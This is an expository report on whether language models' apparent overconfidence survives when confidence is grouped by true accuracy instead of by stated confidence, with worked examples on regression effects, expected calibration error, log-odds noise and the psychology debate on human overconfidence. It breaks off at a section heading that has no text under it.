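# Does language model overconfidence survive when confidence is analysed by true accuracy?

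## Reading confidence against accuracy in both directions

A language model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives many answers a 90% chance of being correct, 90% of them should be correct. If fewer are, researchers usually call the model overconfident, and this is the conclusion they have most often reached about language models. They reach it by grouping answers by stated confidence and then checking how often the answers in each group were correct. One can also group answers by how likely the model was to be right and then check the stated confidence in each group. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same answers.

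Take 100 questions put to one model, and suppose that the true chance of a correct answer is known for each of them.

| Questions | True chance of a correct answer | Stated confidence | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 90% | 36 |
| 40 | 60% | 60% | 24 |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 9 |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 6 |

On eighty questions the stated number is exactly right. On the other twenty it misses by thirty points, ten times in each direction.

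When answers are grouped by stated confidence, the model looks overconfident at the 90% level, because only 42 of the fifty answers stated at 90% (36 plus 6) are correct, which is 84%. When questions are grouped by their true chance of a correct answer, the model looks underconfident at that level. Fifty questions have a 90% chance, and the model states 90% on forty of them and 60% on ten, an average of 84%. The results are reversed at the 60% level. Answers stated at 60% are right 66% of the time, which looks like underconfidence, while questions with a true chance of 60% get an average confidence of 66%, which looks like overconfidence. Over all 100 questions, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%.

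The two groups at the 90% level share forty questions, and their disagreement comes from the other ten in each. Sorting by stated confidence includes ten questions that the model overrated, since its true chance of answering them correctly was below 90%. If we sort by true chance instead, those ten are replaced by questions that the model underrated, giving them less than 90% confidence. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) described this reversal in human judgment in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*.

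The usual reading, *accuracy given confidence*, groups answers by stated confidence and measures the accuracy in each group. The reversed reading, *confidence given accuracy*, groups questions by their true chance of success and averages the stated confidence in each group. The *mean gap* is average stated confidence minus overall accuracy. It involves no grouping, so it is the same in both readings, and here it is zero.

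The usual reading is much easier to carry out because it needs only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, which one pass through a test provides. The reversed reading needs the model's chance of success on each question, and a single mark is a poor estimate of it. If the 100 answers were sorted by their marks, average confidence would be 76.8% for the correct ones and 69.6% for the wrong ones. Treating those groups as having true chances of 100% and 0% would make it seem that the model's confidence barely changes with difficulty. One remedy is to ask the same model the same question many times and use the share of correct answers, called its *success frequency*. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, compute a figure of this kind when they train models to state their confidence.

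### Getting a number out of a model

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told each model to reason through a true-or-false question, give its best answer and add a number from 0.0 to 1.0 for the probability that the answer was correct. They asked for "an honest reflection of how likely you believe it is". On multiple-choice questions, the model gave a probability for every option. The researchers rescaled these probabilities if they did not add up to one, and used the figure for the chosen option as the model's confidence. In one test, they gave the model a ready-made answer, presented it as the model's own earlier one, and asked only how likely it was to be correct.

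Asking a model to state its confidence requires only text input and output, so it works on models whose internals are closed to outsiders. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 15 leading models, both closed and open. Finlay and colleagues list other ways to measure confidence: the probabilities a model assigns to the pieces of text it produces, the agreement among repeated answers, and probes of the model's internal state. One reason to ask the model directly is that the probability it assigns to a piece of text is different from the probability that its answer is correct.

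Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a probability read from the model's internal scores, a percentage the model writes out, and verbal categories the researchers convert to evenly spaced numbers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varies the wording of the request and the scale, such as 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. Other studies ask the model for several candidate answers at once, or for reasoning before the confidence score. After reviewing such variants, *DirEAG* (2026) advises against treating the score as a calibrated probability by default.

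The reversed reading also depends on when the model is asked for its confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then its confidence, so its confidence can reflect both. Finlay and colleagues ask twice, before the reasoning and after the answer. The early number estimates the chance that the model will solve the question, so it is natural to compare it with success frequency. The late number is about one particular answer, and it may reasonably differ from the success frequency because the model can by then use its own working.

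### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

The standard plot of accuracy given confidence is the *reliability diagram*, which comes from weather forecasting. It divides the range of stated confidence into bins, often tenths, and plots a point for each bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that stated confidence was too high for that bin, and a point above it means that confidence was too low. Michael and colleagues add an eleventh bin for answers with a stated confidence of exactly 1.0. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) instead plots each stated value separately, uses larger points for values with more answers, and fits a weighted line through the points.

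For the 100 questions, the diagram has two points, one showing 66% accuracy for answers stated at 60% confidence and the other showing 84% accuracy for answers stated at 90%. The line between them has a slope of 0.6 (18 points of accuracy over 30 of confidence) and crosses the diagonal at 75%. The reversed plot, with true chance on the horizontal axis and average confidence on the vertical, also has points at (60, 66) and (90, 84). The two plots are identical except for their axis labels because the example is deliberately symmetrical, but a point below the diagonal means overconfidence in the first plot and underconfidence in the second.

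Meteorologists distinguish between conditioning on the forecast and conditioning on the outcome. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a joint working group of forecasting researchers, describes the reliability diagram as "conditioned on the forecasts" and recommends pairing it with a plot conditioned on what happened. That second plot sorts by outcome (whether it rained), which, as with the marks above, is not the same as sorting by the chance of rain.

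*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, condenses the reliability diagram into one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is its size, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within it. The weights make a bin with few answers count less than one with many. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, suggests that risk-averse users may also want the largest gap in any bin, which an average can hide. In the example, each bin holds half the answers and has a six-point gap, so the ECE is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 points.

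The absolute value in ECE removes the sign of each bin's gap, so an ECE above zero may mix overconfidence and underconfidence, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out. In the example, the mix is even. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) restores the sign by dropping the absolute value, but the weighted sum then equals overall accuracy minus average confidence. This is the mean gap with its sign reversed, so the information from the bins is lost. *Overconfidence is Key* (2024) gives a case where ECE is 60 points but the signed error is zero. *V-ECE* (2026) reports separate totals for overconfidence and underconfidence, which would be three points each on the 100 questions.

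All of this concerns whether stated confidence matches accuracy on average. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of whether the values match accuracy. A model that stated 75% on all 100 questions would have an ECE of zero but no discrimination. The common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example, the AUROC is 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

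Discrimination depends only on ranking, and *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proves that no order-preserving rescaling changes the AUROC. If someone corrects the model by replacing every 90% with 84% and every 60% with 66%, the AUROC stays at 0.62 and the ECE falls to zero. The model is then perfectly calibrated on the usual reading, but because the ranking errors remain, its calibration gets worse on the reversed reading. Questions with a true chance of 90% now receive 80.4% confidence on average, down from 84%, and questions with a true chance of 60% receive 69.6%, up from 66%.

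### Three meanings of "overconfident"

The word itself adds to the confusion, because researchers use it for at least three properties of a set of answers.

In much of psychology, overconfidence means that average confidence exceeds accuracy. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration*, a study of human probability judgments, measures it as mean stated probability minus proportion correct, and Michael and colleagues adopt the same measure for language models.

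Overconfidence can also mean that judgments are too extreme, which is how Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) define it in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*. On a reliability diagram it appears as a curve flatter than the diagonal. This report calls it *overextremity*, meaning that stated probabilities lie further from their average than the matching accuracies do. In the example, the stated values lie 15 points either side of 75%, and the accuracies only nine. Whether an answer counts as too extreme depends on the reference point. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment in which people judged images of blood cells, measures extremity from 50%, which suits yes-or-no events. An answer stated at 60% and right 66% of the time is not extreme enough when measured from 50%, but measured from the average of 75% it is six points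 too low and fits the same pattern as the inflated 90%. The experiment also separates extremity from over-prediction, which means stating probabilities that tend to be too high across the whole range.

Machine-learning papers also use "overconfidence" in a third sense, high confidence on wrong answers. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, define overconfidence as average confidence over the wrong predictions, and underconfidence as average doubt (one minus confidence) over the correct ones. A model can have both at once. The mean gap equals overconfidence times the share of wrong answers, minus underconfidence times the share of correct ones. Wenger and colleagues prove that the size of the mean gap can never exceed the ECE. The ECE can be larger than the gap, as in the 100 questions, where the gap is zero and the ECE is six points.

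Three models illustrate the differences. Each answers 100 questions, with a true chance of being correct of 90% on half of them and 60% on the other half. The mixed model is the one from the opening table. The shifted model states confidence of 95% and 65%, which is always five points too high. The exact model always states the true chance.

| Model | Mean gap | Slope of the reliability curve | Average confidence on wrong answers |
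|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0 | 0.6 | 69.6% |
| Shifted | +5 points | 1.0 | 71.0% |
| Exact | 0 | 1.0 | 66.0% |

Only the shifted model is overconfident by the mean gap, and only the mixed model is by the slope. The last column is harder to use because it has no natural zero. Even the exact model, which reports its chances correctly, states 66% confidence on average when it is wrong, because it sometimes misses questions it has a 90% chance of getting right. A confident error therefore doesn't prove miscalibration. Users may still fear such errors most, but Martin-Maroto and colleagues show that the ECE of a large test can stay close to zero despite a single wrong answer stated with near-certainty.

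Harvey (1997) complained of this kind of shift in meaning in the human literature, where some of those who explained overconfidence away as a statistical artefact seemed to mean something different by the word. *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) divides overconfidence into overestimating one's performance, overrating oneself against others, and being too certain of one's beliefs. These categories cut across the three meanings above. Michael and colleagues note that one cannot distinguish overestimation from excess certainty by asking for confidence in a single answer.

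### Deferral and abstention

Stated confidence can help decide whether to act on an answer. *Deferral* means passing a case to a person or a stronger system instead of accepting the model's answer, and *abstention* means that the model declines to answer. (*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* instead speaks of deferring *to* a model, which means accepting its answer.) The simplest rule for either is to accept only answers whose stated confidence is above a threshold. Under this rule, discrimination determines how many errors a given amount of checking can catch, and calibration determines whether the stated confidence accurately predicts how many errors remain.

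With the threshold at 80% in the opening example, the system accepts fifty answers and passes on the other fifty. The accepted answers, all stated at 90%, should contain five errors but contain eight. The threshold therefore lets through eight of the 25 total errors, or 32%, a share known as the *miss rate*. With the exact model, the miss rate would be five of 25, or 20%. The mean gap is zero for both models, so it does not show this difference.

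Someone applying the threshold sees only the stated 90%, not the true chance that the answer is correct, and can expect such answers to be right 84% of the time. An auditor may instead want to know what confidence the model states on questions it often gets wrong. Ten of the fifty questions with a true chance of 60% pass the threshold and are not reviewed, while ten of the fifty with a true chance of 90% go to a reviewer, who will usually find nothing to correct.

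## How random error produces opposite findings

In the opening example, the ten overrated questions and the ten underrated ones cancel out over the whole set, but grouping separates them. Similarly, when two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one are, on average, less extreme on the other. Statisticians call this the *regression effect*. Here it works in both directions, and its strength in each depends on how widely the true chances and the stated confidence vary and on the correlation between them.

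### The two regression lines

The true chance of a correct answer is $P$, and the stated confidence is $C$. Their averages are $\mu_P$ and $\mu_C$, their standard deviations are $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_C$, and their correlation is $r$, which we assume is positive.

Suppose we want to predict the true chance from the stated confidence with a straight line $a + bC$, making the average squared error as small as possible. For any slope $b$, the best starting point is $a = \mu_P - b\mu_C$, so the line passes through the point where both quantities are at their average. The average squared error is then

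$$\sigma_P^2 - 2b\,r\,\sigma_P\sigma_C + b^2\sigma_C^2,$$

which is smallest when $b = r\sigma_P/\sigma_C$. Predicting confidence from true chance follows the same steps with the roles exchanged. The two lines are

$$\hat P = \mu_P + r\,\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_C}\,(C-\mu_C), \qquad \hat C = \mu_C + r\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_P}\,(P-\mu_P).$$

The line for $\hat P$ approximates the reliability diagram (accuracy given confidence), and the line for $\hat C$ approximates the reversed plot (confidence given accuracy). Each line matches its plot exactly if the plot's group averages lie on a straight line.

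Multiplying the two slopes gives $r^2$, because the standard deviations cancel. So unless the correlation is perfect, at least one slope must be below 1. In the reliability diagram, a slope below 1 means that accuracy varies less than confidence does, which is overextremity. In the reversed plot, it means that confidence varies less than the true chance does, which looks like excessive caution.

The two readings therefore contradict each other when both slopes are below 1. The slope of $\hat P$ is below 1 when $\sigma_C/\sigma_P$ is greater than $r$, and the slope of $\hat C$ is below 1 when $\sigma_C/\sigma_P$ is less than $1/r$. Together:

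$$r < \frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_P} < \frac{1}{r}.$$

With a correlation of 0.6, this range runs from 0.6 to 1.67, so the readings conflict unless one spread is at least two-thirds larger than the other. With a correlation of 0.9, it runs from 0.9 to 1.11. On both readings, confidence is too extreme above the range and not extreme enough below it. The opening example has equal spreads of 15 points and a correlation of 0.6, so it falls in the middle of the range and both lines have a slope of 0.6.

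The formulas also explain why right-or-wrong marks can replace true chances when we predict them from confidence, but not when we predict confidence from them. If stated confidence has no further connection with the mark once the true chance is fixed, its covariance with the marks equals its covariance with the true chances. Predicting marks from confidence therefore gives the same slope as predicting true chances from confidence, so a reliability diagram doesn't need the true chances. To predict confidence from marks, we divide the covariance by the variance of the marks, which is much larger than the variance of the true chances (0.1875 against 0.0225 in the opening example). The slope falls from 0.6 to 0.072, which is the 7.2-point gap between average confidence on correct answers and on wrong ones. The two covariances can differ when a model states its confidence after answering, since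 that confidence may reflect something about the particular answer.

### Why the mean gap is the same in both directions

Take the usual reading first. In each group of answers with the same stated confidence, subtract the accuracy from the confidence, then average these differences over all groups, weighting each group by its size. Since the group accuracies average out to overall accuracy, the result is

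$$E\bigl[C - E[P\mid C]\bigr] = E[C] - E[P].$$

Now group by true chance, and subtract the true chance from the average confidence in each group. The group averages of confidence average out to overall confidence:

$$E\bigl[E[C\mid P] - P\bigr] = E[C] - E[P].$$

Both are the mean gap. The proof does not assume straight lines, so it holds however the curves bend.

Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, used this fact against the claim that the same judgments can be both overconfident and underconfident. They accepted that the two lines have different slopes, but argued that a slope is the wrong index of overconfidence and that the mean gap is enough to identify it, without any model of random error. They are right if overconfidence means an inflated average. The slope still matters, though, because the mean gap could not reveal the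 extra errors that passed the threshold in the opening example.

One can see how the two quantities fit together by writing out the gap at a single level. The usual reading gives

$$C-\hat P = (\mu_C-\mu_P) + \Bigl(1-r\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_C}\Bigr)(C-\mu_C),$$

and the reversed reading gives

$$\hat C-P = (\mu_C-\mu_P) - \Bigl(1-r\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_P}\Bigr)(P-\mu_P).$$

Each gap is the mean gap plus a term whose size grows with distance from the average. When both slopes are below 1, this term is positive above the average in the usual reading and negative there in the reversed one. A large enough mean gap can outweigh this term.

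### Four cases

The four cases below all have an average accuracy of 70%. Spreads are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Case | Mean confidence | Spread of true chance | Spread of confidence | Correlation | Slope of accuracy on confidence | Slope of confidence on true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 70% | 25 | 25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clustering near the top | 90% | 25 | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
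| Real overextremity | 70% | 15 | 30 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Partial information | 70% | 25 | 15 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.36 |

With random error alone, a stated confidence of 95% goes with an average accuracy of 85%, because 95% is 25 points above the 70% average and the matching accuracy is only 0.6 × 25 = 15 points above it. By the same calculation, a true chance of 95% goes with an average stated confidence of 85%. A researcher using the usual reading would report ten points of overconfidence at the top of the scale, and one using the reversed reading would report ten points of underconfidence. Neither result is evidence that the model is systematically overconfident or underconfident.

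Not every kind of random error produces both findings. In the opening example, the model only ever states 60% or 90%, so an error on a question it has a 90% chance of getting right can only lower the stated number, which pulls the average for those questions down to 84%. If errors were equally likely to go up or down by the same amount, they would cancel out for each true chance. The reversed slope would then be exactly 1, and only the overconfidence in the usual reading would remain.

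*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives an example in which a forecaster predicts a quantity that can take any value, and sees its expected value only through added noise. If the forecaster reports the noisy figure unchanged, the report is right on average for each true expected value but too extreme in the usual reading. Calibrating the report means multiplying its distance from the overall average by $1/(1+\sigma_\nu^2)$, where $\sigma_\nu^2$ is the variance of the noise relative to that of the true values. If the noise variance is one half, the factor is two-thirds. This correction makes the usual slope 1 but lowers the reversed slope from 1 to two-thirds. Probabilities differ because they are limited to between 0 and 1, and those limits turn symmetrical noise into a pull toward the middle.

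When confidence clusters near the top of the scale, the model states close to 90% on almost every question. Average confidence rises by only 0.06 points for each point of true chance, so a question the model has a 30% chance of answering correctly gets 87.6%, and one with a 95% chance gets 91.5%. The reversed line crosses the diagonal where $0.90 + 0.06(P-0.70) = P$, at about 91%. At every true chance below that, average confidence exceeds accuracy. The usual reading also shows overconfidence. Answers stated at 95% are right 77.5% of the time, and the line stays below the diagonal over the entire scale.

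The finding survives because of the mean gap of 20 points. The slopes alone would suggest the opposite problem, since the ratio of spreads (0.2) is below the correlation (0.3) and confidence varies too little on both readings. The model is therefore overconfident but not overextreme. Lowering its confidence by 20 points on every question would remove the mean gap but leave it almost as bad at telling easy questions from hard ones.

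In the case of **real overextremity**, stated confidence is twice as spread out as the true chances, well above the ratio of 1/0.8 = 1.25 at which the two readings begin to agree. Questions with a true chance of 85% get an average confidence of 94%, and questions with a true chance of 55% get 46%. In the usual reading, answers stated at 95% are right 80% of the time. Both readings show overextremity, but the mean gap is zero, so anyone who relied on that gap alone would miss the problem.

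A straight line also can't describe this case over the full range. With a reversed slope of 1.6, average confidence would exceed 100% wherever the true chance is above about 89%, so the real curve has to flatten before that point.

**Partial information.** This reporter is perfectly calibrated, since the usual slope is exactly 1 and the mean gap is zero. Answers stated at 95% are right 95% of the time. But average confidence is 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.25, or 79%, on questions with a true chance of 95%, and 61% on questions with a true chance of 45%. Someone who saw only the reversed plot would think the reporter was badly underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.

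The correlation is 0.6 both here and in the noise case, so it does not show on its own whether the errors would recur. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, distinguish regression caused by measurement error from regression caused by a stable mismatch between confidence and accuracy. If a model states 60% every time it is asked a question it nearly always gets right, asking again will not bring the number closer to its actual accuracy. Separating the two sources requires asking the same questions repeatedly, and a later section explains how to do this.

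### Why an ideal reporter misses the reversed diagonal

The partially informed reporter has made no mistake. Its confidence reflects its lack of information that would distinguish one question from another. Two standards that statisticians use for estimates explain why this puts it off the diagonal in the reversed plot.

An estimator is *unbiased* if, for any fixed true value, its average over all the data that might have turned up equals that value. A *posterior mean* instead holds the data fixed and averages over the possible true values, weighting each by its probability given the data.

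An unbiased reporter lies on the diagonal of the reversed plot, because its confidence on questions with the same true chance averages to that chance. A reporter who states the posterior mean lies on the diagonal of the reliability diagram, because the true chances of all the questions given 80% confidence, for example, average 80%.

The opening example can be turned into a choice between them. Half the questions have a true chance of 90% and half have 60%. The reporter cannot see which kind it faces, but gets a hint of "high" or "low" that is right four times in five. After a "high" hint, the average true chance is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%, and after a "low" hint it is 66%. These are the posterior means. To be unbiased instead, the reporter needs a number $h$ for "high" and a number $l$ for "low" such that

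$$0.8h + 0.2l = 0.90, \qquad 0.2h + 0.8l = 0.60.$$

The only solution is $h = 1$ and $l = 0.5$.

| What the reporter states | After "high" | After "low" | Average confidence at a true chance of 90% | Average confidence at a true chance of 60% | Typical distance from the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hint as it stands | 90% | 60% | 84% | 66% | 13.4 points |
| The posterior mean | 84% | 66% | 80.4% | 69.6% | 12 points |
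| An unbiased estimate | 100% | 50% | 90% | 60% | 20 points |

The typical distance is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared distance. All three policies use the same information and rank the questions in the same order. The unbiased policy is perfect on the reversed plot because it assigns 100% confidence to answers that are wrong 16% of the time, which users would not want from a confidence score.

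*The Bayesian Way* (2025), a text on Bayesian statistics, explains that under a proper prior (an initial probability distribution that adds up to one), the posterior mean has the smallest squared error of any estimate from the same data but is generally biased. The bias pulls the estimate toward the average, which makes the error small, so a good estimate stays near what is typical when evidence is weak.

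No reporter can satisfy both standards except by being right about the true chance every time. *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation* (2015) gives the general result: an estimator that is both unbiased and Bayes has zero average squared error. The proof for confidence takes a few lines. If the usual curve lies on the diagonal, then $E[P\mid C]=C$, and so $E[CP]=E[C^2]$. If the reversed curve does too, then $E[C\mid P]=P$, and so $E[CP]=E[P^2]$. Therefore

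$$E[(C-P)^2] = E[C^2] - 2E[CP] + E[P^2] = 0.$$

An average of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so confidence equals the true chance on every question.

For a calibrated reporter, the reversed slope equals $r^2$, the share of the variance in true chance that the reporter's confidence accounts for. This follows from putting the calibration condition, $\sigma_C = r\sigma_P$, into the formula. In the partial-information case, a perfectly calibrated reporter therefore has a reversed slope of 0.36, and comparing that slope with the diagonal would mistake the reporter's missing knowledge for misplaced caution. A calibrated reporter can never have a reversed slope above 1, however.

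The word "calibrated" can refer to either standard. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?*, compare two medical expert systems on cases where the chance of a disease is 70%. System A always gives 70%. System B, because of severe random noise, gives 100% half the time and 40% the other half. They describe B as well calibrated because its numbers average 70%. Their measure of performance, the average probability assigned to whichever outcome is true, also gives both systems the same score, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. B is perfectly calibrated in the reversed reading, which compares its average forecast with the true chance. In the usual reading, which groups cases by forecast, B is poorly calibrated, because the disease is present in 70% of the cases given 100% and in 70% of those given 40%. If a doctor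 treated every patient given a 100% forecast, three in ten of those treated would not have the disease.

### Random error on the log-odds scale

The slopes describe how confidence and accuracy vary together but don't explain why. Erev and colleagues proposed that people form a true judgment, which random error then disturbs before they state a number. Their simulated data showed overconfidence when analysed one way and underconfidence when analysed the other way. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) assumed perfectly calibrated underlying judgments to work out how much overconfidence error alone would create, and found more than that in their data on people.

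Any model of this kind has to say how the error behaves near the ends of the scale. Adding it directly to the probability can give impossible values, such as 105%. Henrion and colleagues also point out that an error of ten points matters much more at 10%, where it can double the probability or reduce it to zero, than at 50%. They add the error to the *log-odds* instead. The odds of an event are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. The stated confidence is then

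$$C = \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\bigl(\operatorname{logit}(T)+e\bigr), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $T$ is the true judgment and $e$ is random error with an average of zero. (Henrion and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, which only changes the units of the error.) Log-odds can take any value, so the result always lies between 0% and 100%.

In a simple case that can be worked out by hand, the true judgment equals the true chance, and the error either triples the odds or divides them by three, with equal probability. These changes are equal steps up and down on the log-odds scale.

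| True chance | Stated when the error is downward | Stated when the error is upward | Average confidence | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 70% | 43.8% | 87.5% | 65.6% | 4.4 points |
| 80% | 57.1% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 5.3 points |
| 90% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 85.7% | 4.3 points |
| 95% | 86.4% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 2.7 points |
| 99% | 97.1% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 0.6 points |

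At a true chance of 90%, the upward error adds 6.4 points and the downward error takes away 15. The two errors are the same size in log-odds, but the probability scale is compressed near its ends, so average confidence is too low. Below 50% the table is a mirror image, and average confidence is too high. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* describes the same effect in forecasts averaged over many people, where random error pushes the average toward 50%. It does not push the median toward 50%, and arguably does not push the average of the log-odds that way either.

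Henrion and colleagues note that if the error is normally distributed on the log-odds scale, the median stated probability stays equal to the original one, although the mean may move a long way. A reversed plot of median confidence would then lie on the diagonal for a reporter whose only fault was this kind of noise. In the partial-information case, missing information would still pull the median toward the average if confidence is spread evenly around the reversed line. So plotting medians as well as means gives a rough indication of how much of the apparent underconfidence comes from compression of the scale.

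The reversed curve depends only on the error process, but the usual curve also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose half the questions have a true chance of 50% and half have 90%, for an average accuracy of 70%. Only the 90% questions can produce a stated confidence of 96.4%, so the usual reading shows 6.4 points of overconfidence at the top. The reversed reading shows 4.3 points of underconfidence on the same 90% questions. If the set also included many questions with a true chance of nearly 99%, error would lower the stated confidence on some of them to about 96%, and the overconfidence at that level would shrink.

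Average confidence in this set is 67.9%, 2.1 points below accuracy. Random error can therefore change the mean gap, even though the gap is the same in either direction of analysis. When all the true chances are 50% or more, errors that are symmetrical in log-odds can only lower average confidence, so they could not explain a model whose average confidence on such questions is well above its accuracy.

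#### Where the straight lines fail

In the table, the shortfall grows as the true chance rises from 50% to about 80%, then shrinks to almost nothing at 99%. A straight line cannot fit this pattern. The line through the averages at 50% and 90% has a slope of 0.89, and extending it to 99% predicts a shortfall of about five points, but the actual shortfall is 0.6 points. The same happens near 0%, with an excess instead of a shortfall.

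A test made up only of easy questions could mislead in another way. As the true chance rises from 90% to 99%, average confidence rises by 12.7 points, a slope of 1.4. On the straight-line reading, this slope is a sign of real overextremity, but average confidence is too low throughout the range. One should therefore check the curve's height as well as its slope before concluding that a finding survives the change of direction.

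The shape of the curve at its ends depends on the type of error, and researchers have made different assumptions about it. Juslin and colleagues add normally distributed error to the probability itself, on a scale from 50% to 100% for questions with two possible answers, and move any value beyond an end back to that end. Their best-fitting error for people had a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. With an error of that size, a true judgment of 100% produces an average stated confidence of about 94%, because half the errors lower it and the other half give values above 100%, which are moved back to 100%. On the log-odds scale, no finite error can change a judgment of 100%. The two models also give different results near the lower end of the two-choice scale. Error that stops at 50% raises a judgment of 60% to about 62% on average, whereas error that triples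 the odds or divides them by three lowers it to 57.6%.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, put the noise in memory instead. In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by counting remembered episodes in which it happened, and misreads each episode with probability $d$. The average estimate is

$$P + d - 2dP = (1-2d)P + d.$$

This is an exact straight line with a slope of $1-2d$, so the shortfall is largest at the end of the scale. With a misreading rate of 10%, an event that always happened gets an average estimate of 90%. In the opening example, the model gives the wrong one of its two numbers 20% of the time, so the slope is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

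All these models pull average confidence toward the middle of the scale, but their predictions differ greatly for questions a language model almost always gets right. These questions matter in practice because a small change in stated confidence can imply a large change in the error rate. If the true chance of being correct is 99%, tripling the odds raises stated confidence by only 0.7 points but cuts the implied error rate from one in 100 to about one in 300.

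A curve that is straight in log-odds copes better with the ends. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* uses one for its human judges:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \alpha\,\operatorname{logit}(c) + \beta,$$

where $c$ is the stated probability and $p$ the true probability that goes with it. Perfect calibration is $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$. A value of $\alpha$ below 1 means that the stated probabilities are too extreme, and $\beta$ captures over-prediction or under-prediction. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0$, a stated 90% corresponds to a true 79%, and a stated 99% to a true 94%. The curve never leaves the scale.

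Changing the scale does not remove the regression effect, because $\alpha$ still measures accuracy given confidence. Suppose that true log-odds vary across questions with variance $\tau^2$, and that independent error adds variance $\sigma^2$, both normally distributed. Predicting the true log-odds from the stated ones then gives a slope of

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

the same shrinkage that calibrates the noisy forecaster above. When the noise varies as much as the questions do, the slope is one half, even if the judgment underneath is perfect. The fitted $\alpha$ will be close to this value without matching it exactly, because it concerns average probabilities, and the log-odds of an average probability is not the average of the log-odds. In the reversed direction the slope is 1, since errors in log-odds cancel for each true chance. An $\alpha$ below 1 could therefore come from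 a model that exaggerates, from one that answers noisily, or from both.

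## The debate over human overconfidence

Psychologists asked whether flat calibration curves come from exaggeration or from noise long before anyone asked this about language models. By the early 1990s, they had run two large sets of experiments on the probabilities people state. Researchers who studied how people revise their opinions concluded that people were too cautious, while those who studied how sure people are of their answers concluded that people were too confident.

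The experiments on opinion revision used problems whose answers could be calculated. For example, one bag of poker chips might be 70% red and 30% blue, and another 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips from it, putting each one back, and eight are red. By Bayes's theorem, each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. Eight red chips and four blue ones therefore give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. A participant who answers 75% has moved in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call *conservatism*. Because the experimenter can calculate the objective probability for every trial, the obvious analysis is to group trials by that probability and average the participants' answers in each group, which gives confidence given accuracy.

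Participants in calibration studies answered two-choice questions, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, and stated a probability between 50% and 100% that they were right. A single answer is either right or wrong, so researchers pooled answers with the same stated confidence and calculated the proportion that were correct. Confidence was usually higher than that proportion. Plous's *Overconfidence* describes two very hard tests by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. On one, about the origin of children's drawings, people were right 53% of the time with an average confidence of 68%. On the other, about stocks, they were right 47% of the time with an average confidence of 65%.

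Erev and colleagues reanalysed three existing studies and found underconfidence when they grouped the judgments by objective probability, and overconfidence when they grouped the same judgments by stated probability. In those studies, at least, the conflict between the two literatures came from using different regression lines, not from differences in how people behaved. If noise can produce both patterns, how much of the overconfidence in the calibration studies was due to noise?

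### The case for the mean gap

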